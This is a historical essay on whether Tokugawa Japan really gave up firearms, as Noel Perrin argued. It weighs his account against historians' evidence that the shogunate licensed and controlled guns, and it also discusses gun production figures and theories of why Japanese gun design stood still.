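# Did Tokugawa Japan Give Up the Gun? A Disputed Precedent for Relinquishing Technology

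## Guns in Japan and Perrin's claim that they were given up

Japan adopted firearms in the mid-sixteenth century, fought its largest wars with them, and then went more than two hundred years with hardly any fighting. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that during those two centuries the Japanese deliberately abandoned the gun and went back to the sword. Historians of Japan reply that the Japanese kept their guns and regulated them. People who worry about artificial intelligence cite the case because, if Perrin is right, a society once chose to stop using a powerful technology that worked.

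### From Tanegashima to Shimabara, 1543 to 1638

According to the traditional account, guns reached Japan in 1543, when a ship carrying Portuguese traders landed at Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. Two of the traders demonstrated a gun to the island's lord, who bought two. The guns were matchlocks, in which the trigger lowers a burning cord onto the powder. The matchlock remained the standard Japanese firearm until the 1850s.

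The story is less reliable than its precise date suggests. Varley (2007) points out in *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan* that it comes from a chronicle written in 1607, more than sixty years after the event, to celebrate the lord's family. Other guns had almost certainly reached Japan earlier. In 1466 an official from the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa) startled people in Kyoto by firing one into the air. Two years later an army in the civil war of the time used a "fire spear", probably a kind of handgun, and in 1510 a monk reportedly gave a lord of the Hōjō family a gun from China. Pirates who also traded along the East Asian coasts may well have brought more. None of these weapons seems to have changed how the Japanese fought, so 1543 still serves as a rough starting date for the guns that did.

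By about 1545, smiths at Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo were already making their own matchlocks. For some years a gun was rare enough to make a diplomatic present, and in 1552 the shogun gave one to the warlord Uesugi Kenshin in the hope of winning his loyalty. But orders soon ran to hundreds. The Oda family asked for five hundred around 1550 and the Takeda for three hundred in 1555, and the Ōtomo brought 1,200 to the fighting at Moji castle in 1561. Japan had no effective central government in these years, and regional lords, the daimyo, fought one another for territory. A daimyo who neglected guns risked losing his lands to a neighbour who used them. In 1567 Takeda Shingen announced that guns would now be the most important arms, and told his commanders to cut the number of spearmen and give guns to their ablest men.

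Eight years later Shingen's son lost the battle of Nagashino to massed gunfire. Oda Nobunaga, the first of the three warlords who unified the country, placed his gunners behind breastworks and broke the Takeda attack. In the usual account, three thousand guns fired in rotating volleys of a thousand. Historians now doubt the volleys, partly because some of the officers had taken over their units only days before and could not have drilled them in anything so complicated. Lecture notes from the University of Tokyo record the same doubt. Nobunaga probably also had fewer than three thousand guns. Even if the sceptics are right, Nagashino was one of the first battles in which a Japanese army used matchlocks in large numbers outside a fortress.

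When Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, invaded Korea in 1592, roughly 30 percent of the Japanese forces were gunners. (A commonly repeated figure of 40,000 gunners in an army of 160,000 would make it a quarter.) The Date family of Sendai, for example, went from 100 gunners in 1592 to 1,200 at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, where its contingent numbered fewer than 2,700 men. In 1588, before the invasion, Hideyoshi had ordered the collection of weapons from villagers, known as the "sword hunt."

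Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country at the battle of Sekigahara. He became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603 and destroyed his last serious rivals, Hideyoshi's heirs, at the siege of Osaka in 1615. His family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1868.

One more war followed late in 1637, when villagers on the Shimabara peninsula and the Amakusa islands, in the west of Kyushu, rose against crushing taxes and the persecution of Christians. Masterless samurai (members of the hereditary warrior class) joined them. The rebels held a disused castle through the winter against a government army several times their number, and when it fell in the spring of 1638, the besiegers killed nearly everyone inside. Both sides used guns heavily, and Perrin translates a rebel song about the almost constant firing.

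The rebellion hardened the shogunate's suspicion of foreigners, which had already led it to restrict overseas trade. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639, moved the Dutch to Dejima, an island in Nagasaki harbour, and confined the Chinese to one part of the same port. Trade with the Koreans, the Ryukyuans and the Ainu of the far north continued, so the country was never sealed, but the Dutch were now the only Europeans still trading there. Japan had no other serious civil conflict until the shogunate's last years. According to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, men with battlefield experience were already becoming scarce when a handbook for common soldiers was compiled between 1657 and 1683.

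### Perrin's account

Perrin was a professor of English at Dartmouth College, an essayist and a part-time farmer, not a historian of Japan. An essay in the Nippon Foundation's online library traces his interest in Japan's guns to his service in the Korean War. When the American forces neared the Chinese border, he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached it centuries earlier. He knew the samurai from popular images as a man with two swords, and he wondered where the guns had gone.

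The book came out almost thirty years later, heavily illustrated and about 120 pages long. Perrin read no Japanese. According to estcrh (2016), a collector who defends the book on a forum for Japanese arms, Perrin relied on translators, scholars' advice and a year's fellowship, and estimated that he had seven or eight hundred sources. He read widely, but not knowing Japanese was a real handicap, since the records that would show who owned guns in a given village or domain (the territory a daimyo ruled) are in Japanese.

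Much of the book describes how well the Japanese mastered guns. Japanese smiths copied the matchlock and improved it, for example by adding a waterproof cover that let a man fire in the rain. Perrin believed that by the end of the sixteenth century Japan had probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its guns and the skill of its gunners, and that it lagged only in artillery. He also describes the decline of an older etiquette of war. Japanese armies used to exchange ritual compliments before they fought, and in 1548, as Perrin tells it, a force with matchlocks lost a battle because its men had been busy with the compliments and were not ready to fire. At Nagashino, Nobunaga allowed no introductions and kept his gunners out of sight.

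In a passage that estcrh copies out in a later thread, Perrin wrote that firearms were "at their height" in the half century after Nagashino, but that resistance to them was growing in the same period from the discovery that "efficient weapons tend to overshadow the men" who use them. Ieyasu took control of the making and buying of guns, then gradually ordered fewer while paying the gunsmiths whether or not they made any. No shogun ever outlawed the gun. Kirkus Reviews (1979) expected readers to find this patient method at least as intriguing as the motives behind it. After the Shimabara rebellion, the samurai "went back to taking fencing lessons", according to a line quoted by a reviewer on the forum MartialTalk.

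Perrin's best evidence that the Japanese chose not to adopt better guns comes from their dealings with the Dutch. In 1636 Dutch traders gave the shogun a dozen flintlock pistols, which strike their own spark and need no burning cord. Perrin wrote that the shogun was "simply not interested", as quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a sympathetic 2021 essay. In 1643 a party of samurai fired flintlock muskets aboard a Dutch ship, but the Japanese still did not adopt them. They even had mechanical flint-and-steel lighters, which they used to light their pipes. "Why bother, if you don't want to use guns at all?" Perrin asked, in a passage that the blog *Books & Authors* reproduces. This is strong evidence that ignorance was not the reason, but much weaker evidence of an aversion to guns, because a government with plenty of serviceable matchlocks and no apparent enemy had little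 reason to buy anything better.

Perrin also quotes John Rodgers, an American naval officer who landed in 1855 on Tanegashima, the island where European guns had first reached Japan. Rodgers thought that the people there "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms", but this is one visitor's impression of a country that restricted contact with foreigners.

According to *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018), a critical article by an arms-control researcher at Meiji University in Tokyo, Perrin claims that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. This is more careful than summaries of Perrin's book, which tend to describe the abandonment as total. There were many exceptions, and Perrin himself records many of them. Samurai still hunted with guns, and gunsmiths still filled a small government order. Cannon stood along the coast,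 although a Swedish visitor reported in 1776 that their crews tested them only once in seven years. Thousands of old matchlocks lay in storehouses, in such good condition that the government that replaced the shogunate in 1868 fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and issued them to its troops.

Perrin's narrower claim is that the Japanese stopped fighting with guns, stopped improving them and made very few. He also makes the wider claim that guns all but disappeared from Japanese life. The details he gives support the narrower claim far better, though the book's title and later fame depend on the wider one. A country that leaves its guns in storage during a long peace has not relinquished them in the sense that matters for nuclear weapons or AI, where the hope is that people would stop making and using the technology and keep refusing it even when they had a use for it.

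### The reasons he gave

In *Giving Up the Gun*, Perrin gives five reasons, all listed in a reader's review on the book's Goodreads page. Watt's review stresses one, and the Nippon Foundation essay gives three.

Perrin begins with the size of the warrior class. By his count, samurai were about 8 percent of the Japanese population (the usual estimate now is about 6 percent), while nobles were about 1 percent of the population in Europe. Samurai had spent their lives learning the sword, the bow and the spear, and were shocked that, in Perrin's words, "a farmer with a gun could kill the toughest Samurai". European knights objected to guns for the same reason, but there were far fewer of them.

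The next reason is safety from invasion. Japan is a group of islands, its soldiers had a fearsome reputation, and Perrin thought foreigners had come to see it as impossible to conquer. It could therefore safely fall behind in weapons, which no state on the European mainland could do.

His remaining reasons are cultural. The sword meant more in Japan than in Europe. It was the visible mark of a samurai's rank, people called it his soul, and fine blades were major works of art. Perrin tells of a besieged lord who, seeing that all was lost, asked the enemy to take his sword collection out of the castle so that it would survive. The fighting stopped while his men handed over the blades, wrapped in bedding. It resumed the next day, and the lord died. Perrin also cites a general reaction against Western things, in which guns were associated with Christianity and the European attitude to trade.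 His last reason is aesthetic. He argues that handling a sword well is graceful and firing a matchlock is not, as the awkward postures in the Japanese gunnery manuals he reproduces show.

These reasons are of two kinds, which Perrin does not always keep apart. Class feeling, the cult of the sword, hostility to the West and good taste might each explain why powerful people wanted fewer guns. Safety from invasion explains why they could act on that wish. Perrin observes that Europeans also disliked the gun and that their reaction came to nothing, so dislike alone cannot be enough. The number of samurai and the absence of an enemy must explain most of the difference.

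The samurai's dislike of guns is also in some doubt. Perrin's own illustrations include samurai on horseback with matchlock pistols and a group of men wearing two swords whom he calls "gentlemen musketeers", and he knew that samurai fighting in Korea had asked for more guns. This evidence fits resentment of peasants with guns better than contempt for the gun itself.

### The lesson he drew

Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind, and in the book he was careful about the comparison. He conceded that Japan's experience was "no exact analogy to the world's present dilemma about nuclear weapons", as quoted in Rain's magazine review *Giving Up the Bomb*. He needed only one real case of a people giving up an advanced weapon for a more primitive one to refute the belief that this can never happen. He was less guarded when he recommended the story as encouragement for efforts at nuclear control.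 The Nippon Foundation essay attributes to him the claim that Japan's experiment "should be a model for the whole world".

Perrin was mainly arguing against fatalism about technology. He complained that people talk of progress as if it were a force outside human control, when it is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". He quotes the British historian Arnold Toynbee, who thought that many people would vote to undo three centuries of technical advance if a vote could do it. Perrin's example of Japan is more moderate. By his account, the country prospered under the Tokugawa and kept developing its civilian techniques while its weapons stayed the same, so a society could apparently halt one line of technology without halting the others.

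Perrin's book closes with two conclusions. The first is that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with prosperous and civilized life". The second is that people have more control over what they know how to make than Westerners generally believe, and need not be its "passive victims". The second follows if Perrin's story is true. The first does not seem to follow, because gunmaking was a small trade and its decline shows little about growth in the rest of the economy. That conclusion also fits poorly with his own account of a country that kept inventing things.

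### The first readers

The early reviews were mostly favorable. Kirkus called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock" and took it as proof that it could be done. Rain's reviewer read the book alongside a volume of papers on the dangers of nuclear war and advised readers to start with Perrin, who would give them historical grounds for what otherwise seemed an inconceivable leap of faith. Edwin Reischauer, a leading American historian of Japan and a former ambassador there, gave the publisher generous praise for the book's storytelling and detail.

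The sharpest early review appeared in the alumni magazine of Perrin's own college. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story and did not dispute the facts, but objected to the conclusions Perrin drew from them. Watt, a historian of the French army mutinies of 1917 and the German revolution, noted that the Japanese gave up the gun during a prolonged peace, in a feudal society, within a "closed" nation. He was not at all sure that such an oddity could establish that technology in general is controllable. As for Perrin's claim about a no-growth economy, he could not see "any way that the event proves that at all".

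Watt is right about the economy. The strength of his other objection depends on how much Perrin is trying to prove. One case, however unusual its circumstances, is enough to refute the claim that no society has ever given up a weapon. But to judge whether other countries could do the same, we have to consider those circumstances, and nuclear powers in 1979 shared none of the ones Watt lists.

Conrad Totman, a historian of Tokugawa Japan, went further in his review and questioned whether Japan had turned back from guns at all. "Guns went out of style because war ended," he wrote. Once the samurai had stopped fighting one another and the public was defenceless, guns were a needlessly expensive and cumbersome way of keeping order. On this view, the fencing lessons and the unwanted Dutch pistols are what one would expect of any army with nobody to fight, and Perrin was wrong to conclude that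 Japan had decided to give up guns.

In Japan, Perrin's book was championed by its translator, the economic historian Kawakatsu Heita. The defence set out in the Nippon Foundation essay rests mainly on the scale of the event. According to this argument, firearms and nuclear weapons are the two great revolutions in the history of arms. Japan was the only non-Western country to mass-produce guns in the later sixteenth century, and it gave them up even after seeing conclusively that the sword was powerless against them. The argument holds that this defied all expectation, yet an American had to point it out and no Japanese school history mentions it.

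The same essay finds some truth in Perrin's reasons for the abandonment but considers it implausible that any nation would settle a question of military survival on ethical or aesthetic grounds. It proposes looking instead at the shogunate's philosophy of government, in comparison with the expanding states of Europe and with China. This is a considerable concession from an essay sympathetic to the book, since it accepts the abandonment as fact but rejects much of Perrin's account of why it happened.

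The essay also complains that Japanese firearms specialists dismissed the book over "a few minor factual errors". Enomoto cites historians with a much larger objection, that Perrin's central claim has no basis in the facts or the existing archives and that both warriors and villagers kept their guns.

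## The historians' case that guns were controlled, not abandoned

Most of the research that now counts against Perrin appeared after his book. Historians had written little about guns in Tokugawa villages before the 1980s, and most of what they have written since is in Japanese. *Gun Surveys, Hunting and Animal Damage in the Kaga Domain* (Andō 2023) identifies Tsukamoto Manabu's 1983 book on the shogunate's policies towards animals as the first study of the village gun as a farm tool. Fujiki Hisashi re-examined the sword hunt, and Takei Kōichi published a book in 2010 whose title means roughly "the farmers who did not let go of their guns". In English the main works are David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), an essay by Anne Walthall on guns and samurai status, and Enomoto's article.

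### The sword hunt

The first article of Hideyoshi's 1588 order, which Murakami reproduces in *Regional Differences in Hunters' Guns*, forbade farmers in every province to own swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other weapon. Fujiki thought the order's real aim was narrower. The second article mentions only swords and short swords, and the collectors brought in mostly blades. One return, from Kaga province, lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears but no guns. Another, made at Senboku in 1590, lists 26 guns and almost 3,000 blades. Enomoto adds that some orders of the time expressly let villagers keep guns for shooting boar, deer and other pests. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, the government banned firing a gun but not owning one.

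Fujiki concluded that Hideyoshi wanted to make wearing a sword a licensed privilege, so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. He argued that losing the right to wear a sword was quite different from losing every weapon in the house. Some later lords did not insist on this visible distinction. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, lord of Kumamoto in Kyushu, ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and headmen to carry a long sword as well, and he penalised those who did not.

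Hatanaka, in a review of Fujiki's *Katanagari*, accepts these facts but not the conclusion. Hideyoshi did confiscate weapons, and from then on the law held that farmers ought not to have any, so in that sense the order was a disarmament, even if many weapons survived it. This is a fair point about the law, but it does not help Perrin much, because his wider claim is that the guns themselves all but disappeared.

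### What the counts record

Officials counted guns for different purposes, so the surviving figures are not all of the same kind.

| Place and date | Guns | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| All Japan, Tokugawa period | 150,000–200,000 | Modern estimate based on the number of samurai |
| Kumamoto villages, 1634 | 1,630 | The lord's survey of the main parts of his domain |
| Kumamoto villages, 1641 | 2,173 | The same lord's later survey |
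| Karatsu domain, after the rebellion of 1637–38 | 324 | Weapons seized from surviving rebels |
| Matsumoto domain, 1687 | Over 1,000 in villages, 200 held by warriors | Domain records |
| Shiiba mountain villages, 1745 | 436 among 955 households | Record of hunting guns |
| Shiiba mountain villages, 1836 | 586 | Record of hunting guns |

The national figure is the least reliable. Sugawa Shigeo, a specialist on the matchlock, estimated it from the size of the samurai class, so it may omit many village guns. Japan had about thirty million people in the eighteenth century, so 200,000 guns would be one for every 150 people. Nobody knows how far the total had fallen since the wars. Some writers put it at 300,000 in the 1550s, but Murakami treats that figure as hearsay, and Japanese smiths would have had to make nearly all of those guns within about a decade.

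The local surveys are much better evidence. The lord of Kumamoto found a third more guns in 1641 than in 1634, although by Perrin's account the gun was going out of use in those years. He may have searched more thoroughly the second time. The lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from villagers who had just fought in the worst rebellion of the century. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the rebellion, and the successor it appointed gave the guns back as soon as he took office in 1639. The shogunate would hardly have let him rearm those villagers if it had been trying to rid the country of guns.

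Takei and Enomoto also conclude that villagers generally owned more guns than the warriors of their domain. Their example of Matsumoto supports this well. Their other example, the small domain of Mibu, is weak evidence because they compare 158 village guns in 1863 with the 80 guns that the lord had to keep ready for war in 1633.

### How a village gun was licensed

The shogunate began its gun controls in the Kantō, the region around Edo, where it feared that masterless samurai would turn to banditry. In 1657 it restricted village guns there to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops. In 1661 (1662 by Andō's dating) it ordered local lords and magistrates to license hunters and confiscate all other guns. They seem to have been slow to comply, since the shogunate repeated the order in 1675 and did not carry out a survey until 1676.

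The fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, extended the system to the whole country in 1687. He did so as part of his "laws of compassion", which punished cruelty to animals. His officials sorted village guns into three categories:

- hunters' guns, which could fire live ammunition;
- guns for scaring animals away from crops, which could fire only blanks;
- guns for self-defence, which could be loaded but which officials very rarely licensed.

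Guns classed as farm tools were physically the same as other guns. Most village guns took a ball of about 11 to 13 millimetres, and Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, notes that this was large enough to kill a man. A gun counted as a farm tool because of the purpose stated on its licence, which usually stayed with the gun from one generation to the next.

A farmer who wanted a gun first needed his village's approval. In one case that Enomoto takes from Takei, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted. The domain entered each approved gun in a register and issued the permit on a wooden tag. Hunters owned their guns, while farmers, at least in law, borrowed theirs from the lord. A "two-season gun" was supposed to go back to the authorities outside the growing season, and a "four-season gun" for a few days each year.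 According to SamuraiWiki (2012), an online encyclopedia that summarises Howell's article, most of these guns probably stayed in the farmhouse all year.

The village also had to look after the guns. It reported repairs and replacements, sealed unused guns, and found a new holder when the old one died or could no longer see well enough to shoot. Repairs could be expensive. In 1729 Sanbagawa, a village in the hills north-west of Edo, received a gunsmith's bill for more than 11 *ryō* of gold for repairing 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels.

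The shogunate relaxed the rule about blanks in 1689, allowing farmers to use live ammunition for a fixed number of days when boar or deer were ruining the crops or wolves were attacking people. Farmers had to give their reasons beforehand and bury the carcass instead of selling or eating it. The shogunate dropped the restriction in 1709, a few months after Tsunayoshi's death, and in the 1720s it was encouraging villages to borrow as many guns as they needed.

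Historians disagree about what the system was for. Tsukamoto thought that the survey of 1687 was meant partly to disarm the people, although the authorities had to leave many guns in the villages because their own soldiers could not control the animals. Nesaki Mitsuo, who has studied the laws of compassion, replies that it was meant to stop cruel killing, not to disarm the people. According to Takei, the earlier surveys in the Kantō targeted bandits, while Tsunayoshi's was about managing farm and hunting tools. None of the three describes an attempt to get rid of guns altogether.

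Because a licence took time and officials might refuse it, many villagers made, bought or resold guns without one. The authorities called these "hidden guns", and in the early nineteenth century they began to worry that outlaw gangs would get them. Inspectors in the late 1830s found hidden guns in 498 Kantō villages. They promised not to punish owners who came forward, which suggests that they were more interested in an accurate register than in convictions. At Sanbagawa the village officers counted 94 guns a week before the inspectors arrived, then found six more on a recount. Despite the name, farmers kept most hidden guns in plain sight and fired them at boar, as other gun owners did.

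### The samurai's guns

Many samurai took shooting lessons as well as the fencing lessons to which Perrin says they returned. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship. Satō, in *On the "Extracts from the Secret Book of Guns"*, describes a similar secret manual, dated 1613, that survives at a Tokyo university. Lauro writes that more than two hundred schools appeared during the Tokugawa period, teaching men to shoot and to make bullets, powder and match cord. The Fukui domain included gunnery among its eight official martial arts and appointed at least two instructors for each, according to Nagano's *Martial Arts Training in the Fukui Domain*. Tsunayoshi had to urge his samurai to practise archery, riding and swordsmanship as well as shooting, which they apparently preferred.

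Guns were also prominent in ceremony. Daimyo had to spend alternate years in Edo, and they travelled there with armed processions whose size the shogunate regulated. Lauro describes a painting of the lord of Tsuyama entering his castle town in 1817 with 812 people. Ten foot soldiers carrying matchlocks in scarlet woollen bags lead the main body. Gunners from Sendai marched through castle towns with their match cords lit. The shoguns added a ritual volley to their New Year ceremonies in 1620. Their hunts, at which they commanded thousands of men, doubled as military exercises. Yoshimune, who came from a branch of the family and needed to look like a warrior, revived these hunts in 1725 and 1726.

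All this is hard to reconcile with a general contempt for guns among samurai, but it is much weaker evidence that they were ready to use guns in battle. Walthall, whom Lauro quotes, argues that shooting had changed from a drill into an art, "not mere gunnery but the discipline of gunmanship", and that it suited the target range better than the battlefield, which is close to Perrin's view.

### Lords and protesters did not shoot at each other

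Villagers once fought one another with whatever weapons they had. In 1592 two villages near Osaka fought over irrigation water, and Hideyoshi had 83 of the farmers crucified. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to execute the whole village if they did. In later disputes, villagers increasingly used sickles, hoes and axes.

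A similar restraint developed between villagers and their lords. Protests against taxes were common, and protesters sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. Lords did not fire on the crowd. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the shogunate had made the lords' restraint a rule. A lord could use guns against protesters only if they had used them first and the shogunate gave permission. Enomoto, following Fujiki and Takei, explains the restraint by what each side stood to lose. Protesters usually wanted lower taxes and had no wish to overthrow anyone, while a lord who shot his own farmers would no longer seem fit to govern them.

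Fujiki called the rarity of shooting over two centuries a miracle of history. He believed that people remembered the civil wars, did not want them back, and in effect sealed up their own weapons. Hatanaka objects that the rebellion of 1637–38 and the disorders of the nineteenth century shorten the period to roughly a century and a half. Hatanaka also argues that protesters were petitioning a ruler whose authority they accepted, so bringing weapons that the law forbade them to use would have ruined their case. On this view, prudence is enough to explain why villagers left their guns at home, without any shared desire for peace.

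The evidence does not show whether the villagers were prudent or peace-loving, since they would have behaved the same way in either case. Although Fujiki rejected Perrin's facts and held that the people still had their guns, he oddly drew a rather similar moral, that they had chosen not to use them.

This restraint weakened as public order declined. Howell finds that from the 1840s guns in the villages around Edo became weapons again, as people grew afraid of masterless samurai, gangs and vagrants. Villagers collected their guns to drive gangs away, and officials usually rewarded them for it. By the 1860s the authorities were organising farmers into gun squads. Sanbagawa promised two hunters and twelve holders of four-season guns to help put down a samurai revolt in 1864. Hiroshima domain had long restricted village guns, but in 1863 and 1864 it encouraged farmers to buy them.

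Protesters kept to the old rule longer than the authorities did. *The Chichibu Incident Seen from Its Weapons* (Kawamoto, 2003) shows that the leaders of a large rising west of Edo in 1866 told people to bring sickles, saws and axes but not swords or spears, and that people obeyed. The authorities used village gun squads to help suppress it. In 1884, the organisers of another rising in the same district told people to bring guns.

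### What Perrin's defenders can still say

Officials confiscated many guns during the same surveys that prove villagers had them. In Matsumoto they inspected 1,040 village guns, evidently the "over 1,000" that historians cite against Perrin, and confiscated 500. For the large domain of Kishū, Tsukamoto's figures as reported in English are 3,983 hunters' guns, 3,011 guns for scaring animals and 8,013 confiscated. The 8,013 may in fact be the total that officials counted, since it is not much larger than the other two figures combined. Owari's figures show the same pattern, with 3,080 guns reported as confiscated and 2,780 licensed. If so, Kishū officials took about a thousand guns out of eight thousand, which is still a large number but a much smaller share than the reported figures suggest.

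The best case for Perrin's side is Kaga, the largest domain in the country, which came close to disarming its villages for two or three generations. Andō infers that after a survey in 1688 it confiscated every village gun that it had not already issued or approved, leaving only 109. In 1755 it still reported no more than 120. By the 1740s boar and deer were overrunning the fields, villagers were standing guard day and night, and the foot soldiers sent by the domain could not hit animals hiding in the undergrowth. Local officials eventually pointed out that two of the original guns had burned and four had never been delivered, so the domain could issue six without exceeding the old total. It agreed to four. Kaga had also kept the guns it confiscated more than eighty years before, and in 1772 it began lending some of them out because farmers needed them. By about 1807 just two parts of the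 domain had 356 guns between them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "giving up", which can refer to owning guns, making them, using them against people or improving them. The evidence plainly shows that villagers and samurai both owned guns throughout the period, and officials recorded these weapons. It also shows that gunsmiths kept making them, although their output fell a long way after the mid-seventeenth century.

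Perrin was largely right that the Japanese very rarely shot one another between 1638 and the 1840s. But "control" describes this better than "relinquishment", because they had not renounced using guns against people. The shogunate expected daimyo to keep gunners for war, the rule about protesters allowed lords to shoot back, and farmers took up their guns against people once they felt unsafe.

Village registers and procession paintings, if anything, support Perrin's claim that Japan stopped improving its guns, since the guns in them are matchlocks throughout.

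## Why military gunnery stood still, and why that ended

A Japanese gunner of 1840 carried much the same weapon as his ancestor at Shimabara. Perrin and his critics agree on this but explain it differently. If official restriction kept guns from improving, gunmaking should have shrunk once the shogunate took control of the gunsmiths, and better guns should have appeared wherever the controls were loose. If the cause was that samurai disliked guns, or feared that commoners with guns would threaten their rank, they should have resisted new models even when an enemy threatened them. If the cause was the absence of war, gun design should have stayed the same whatever the rules were, and changed again when a dangerous enemy appeared.

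### The licensed gunsmiths

In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and gunpowder to settle at Nagahama, beside the gunmaking village of Kunitomo. They could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report each order to Edo before selling a gun. A commissioner of guns enforced the rules and, according to *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The shogun's orders were too few to live on, so some smiths turned to making swords or tools and others left for towns such as Sakai. The shogunate paid the gunmakers a stipend, whether or not they made any guns, to keep them at Nagahama and stop them looking for unauthorised customers. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones were working there on these terms.

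On paper this was close to a monopoly, but Sakai, near Osaka, kept making guns, including some for the shogunate. Sakai City's historical chronology records that a smith there made a large gun on the shogunate's orders in 1611, four years after the Nagahama rules.

The output figures for the two towns come from several historians and do not all measure the same thing.

| Place and date | Guns |
|---|---|
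| Sakai, 1620s | About 290 a year |
| Sakai, 1653 | 3,883 |
| Sakai, 1657 | 2,483 |
| Sakai, 1660s | About 2,500 a year |
| Sakai, 1688–1704 | About 500, or fewer than 50 |
| Nagahama, to 1673 | 53 large and 334 small |
| Nagahama, early eighteenth century | 34 or 35 large and 250 small |

Sakai's output grew more than eightfold between the 1620s and the 1660s, long after licensing began. Part of this growth was recovery from the fighting that had burned down nearly the whole town in 1615. Even so, a government determined to end gunmaking would hardly have let one town make 3,883 guns in a year. The other explanations don't easily explain the boom either, because it came at least fifteen years after the last battle, when, according to Perrin, the samurai had gone back to their fencing lessons.

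Later writers attribute both figures for 1688–1704 to the historian Udagawa Takehisa, but the two cannot both be right. Sakai still had 67 gunsmiths in 1695. An output of 500 guns a year works out to seven or eight per smith, while fewer than fifty works out to less than one. The higher figure is therefore more plausible, although smiths also earned money from repairs. Production fell steeply in either case, and by 1715 only about twenty gunsmiths were left.

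*Putting the genie back in the barrel* gives the Nagahama figures for 1625–1673 and 1706–1714 as standing orders. In the first period, the order was for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. On this reading, Nagahama's average declined from about 190 guns a year to about 140 but did not collapse. This makes better sense than treating the figures as totals for each period. Adding those totals together would leave out the three decades in between, and they would imply that output rose from about eight guns a year to more than thirty, when everyone agrees that it fell.

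Tsukamoto, the historian of village guns, places the sharpest falls in production around 1673 and 1704. Both came after the shogunate tightened its licensing of village guns, first around Edo and then across the country. The timing suggests that restricting buyers did more to reduce gunmaking than restricting makers had. Guns also lasted for generations, so a village that already had enough guns mostly needed them repaired.

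Licensed makers also lost business to rural smiths, who could often sell a gun without the official approval that Kunitomo and Sakai smiths needed for their orders. Kunitomo smiths received permission to take private commissions only in 1731, and Sakai smiths only in 1746. By then local smiths had taken over much of the trade. Gunmaking therefore declined less in the country as a whole than it did in these two famous centres.

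*Visualising Matchlock Making with 3D Computer Graphics* (Hayashi, 2024) reports that Sakai's five old gunsmithing houses dwindled from the middle of the Tokugawa period, while the town's Inoue house increased its output. Sakai City and Kansai University jointly studied the more than 20,000 documents that the Inoue family kept, and the city reports that new orders were still rising late in the period.

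### Could the daimyo still get guns?

Alexander Astroth made the fullest case that restriction was the cause in a 2013 article in an Emory University history journal. He argues that gunmaking and innovation ceased because the shogunate "deliberately put an end to" them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. Licensing cut off the daimyo's domestic supply of guns, and limits on foreign trade cut off imports. Since the daimyo could not arm themselves, the shogunate did not need to make many guns or improve them.

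The shogunate feared guns in the hands of daimyo. Guards at the checkpoints on the roads to Edo watched above all for guns entering the city and for daimyo's wives, who lived there as hostages, leaving it. But the evidence does not support the claim that the daimyo were cut off from guns. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up a secret gun works that operated until the nineteenth century. Other domains quietly built up arsenals too. The Inoue house kept registers of its daimyo customers, and Sakai City Museum has exhibited one from about 1800 and another from 1842. The registers show that daimyo could deal with a leading gunmaker, though not how many new guns each lord bought.

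Sendai was a rich domain with its own gun works, outside the commissioner's control. If restriction held back design, we would expect Sendai to have made better guns. MLIT describes its guns as practical and reliable, with an external lock spring and sometimes a decorated stock, but they were not a new kind of weapon. The permissions of 1731 and 1746 did not lead to one either. Neither case is a clean test, because Sendai's secrecy may have discouraged experiment and the permissions did not fully free the trade, but both count against Astroth. The controls probably made guns scarcer and more expensive, but they do not explain why the Japanese kept making the same gun.

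### The argument from peace

Peter Lorge, a historian of Asian warfare, supports Totman's explanation that guns went out of style because war had ended. He writes that Japan's gunpowder revolution was "not so much halted or reversed as rendered irrelevant by peace". The explanation accounts for Sendai, because a lord who wanted to be safe from the shogun needed guns only as good as the shogun's, which were matchlocks.

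Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later turned to AI governance, proposed a general theory of this kind in a 2015 journal article, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. People may reject a technology for many reasons, but where societies compete for wealth and military power, a society that rejects a useful technology falls behind its rivals. It must then copy them or risk defeat. Over time, competition pushes all of them towards the same techniques, whatever their people would have preferred.

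For this to happen, the rivalry must be serious enough to endanger those who fall behind, the technology must give a real advantage, and successful techniques must be able to spread by imitation or conquest. In Tokugawa Japan, better guns would still have been an advantage in a war, and Japanese smiths could have copied them, as they had copied the first matchlocks. But no rivalry was serious enough to endanger those who fell behind. Dafoe therefore uses Japan both as a rare case of a society controlling a military technology and as an example of the limits of that control, which lasted only until stronger powers arrived.

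The theory fits the dates well, but it explains only why Japan could safely keep its old guns, not why it did. A country without enemies might still improve its guns for hunting, for prestige or out of curiosity, so cost, regulation and taste are still part of the explanation.

In *Guns and Government* (1995), Morillo asks whether guns had transformed Japanese warfare in the first place. Historians of Europe call the growth of large infantry armies between about 1450 and 1800 the "military revolution". Geoffrey Parker, its best-known historian, attributes it largely to gunpowder. Cannon made medieval castles obsolete, and the new forts that could withstand cannon took long sieges to capture. These sieges required bigger armies, which forced governments to become more efficient. Morillo suspects that the efficient governments came first. The question is hard to settle from European evidence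 because guns and governments developed together there over centuries.

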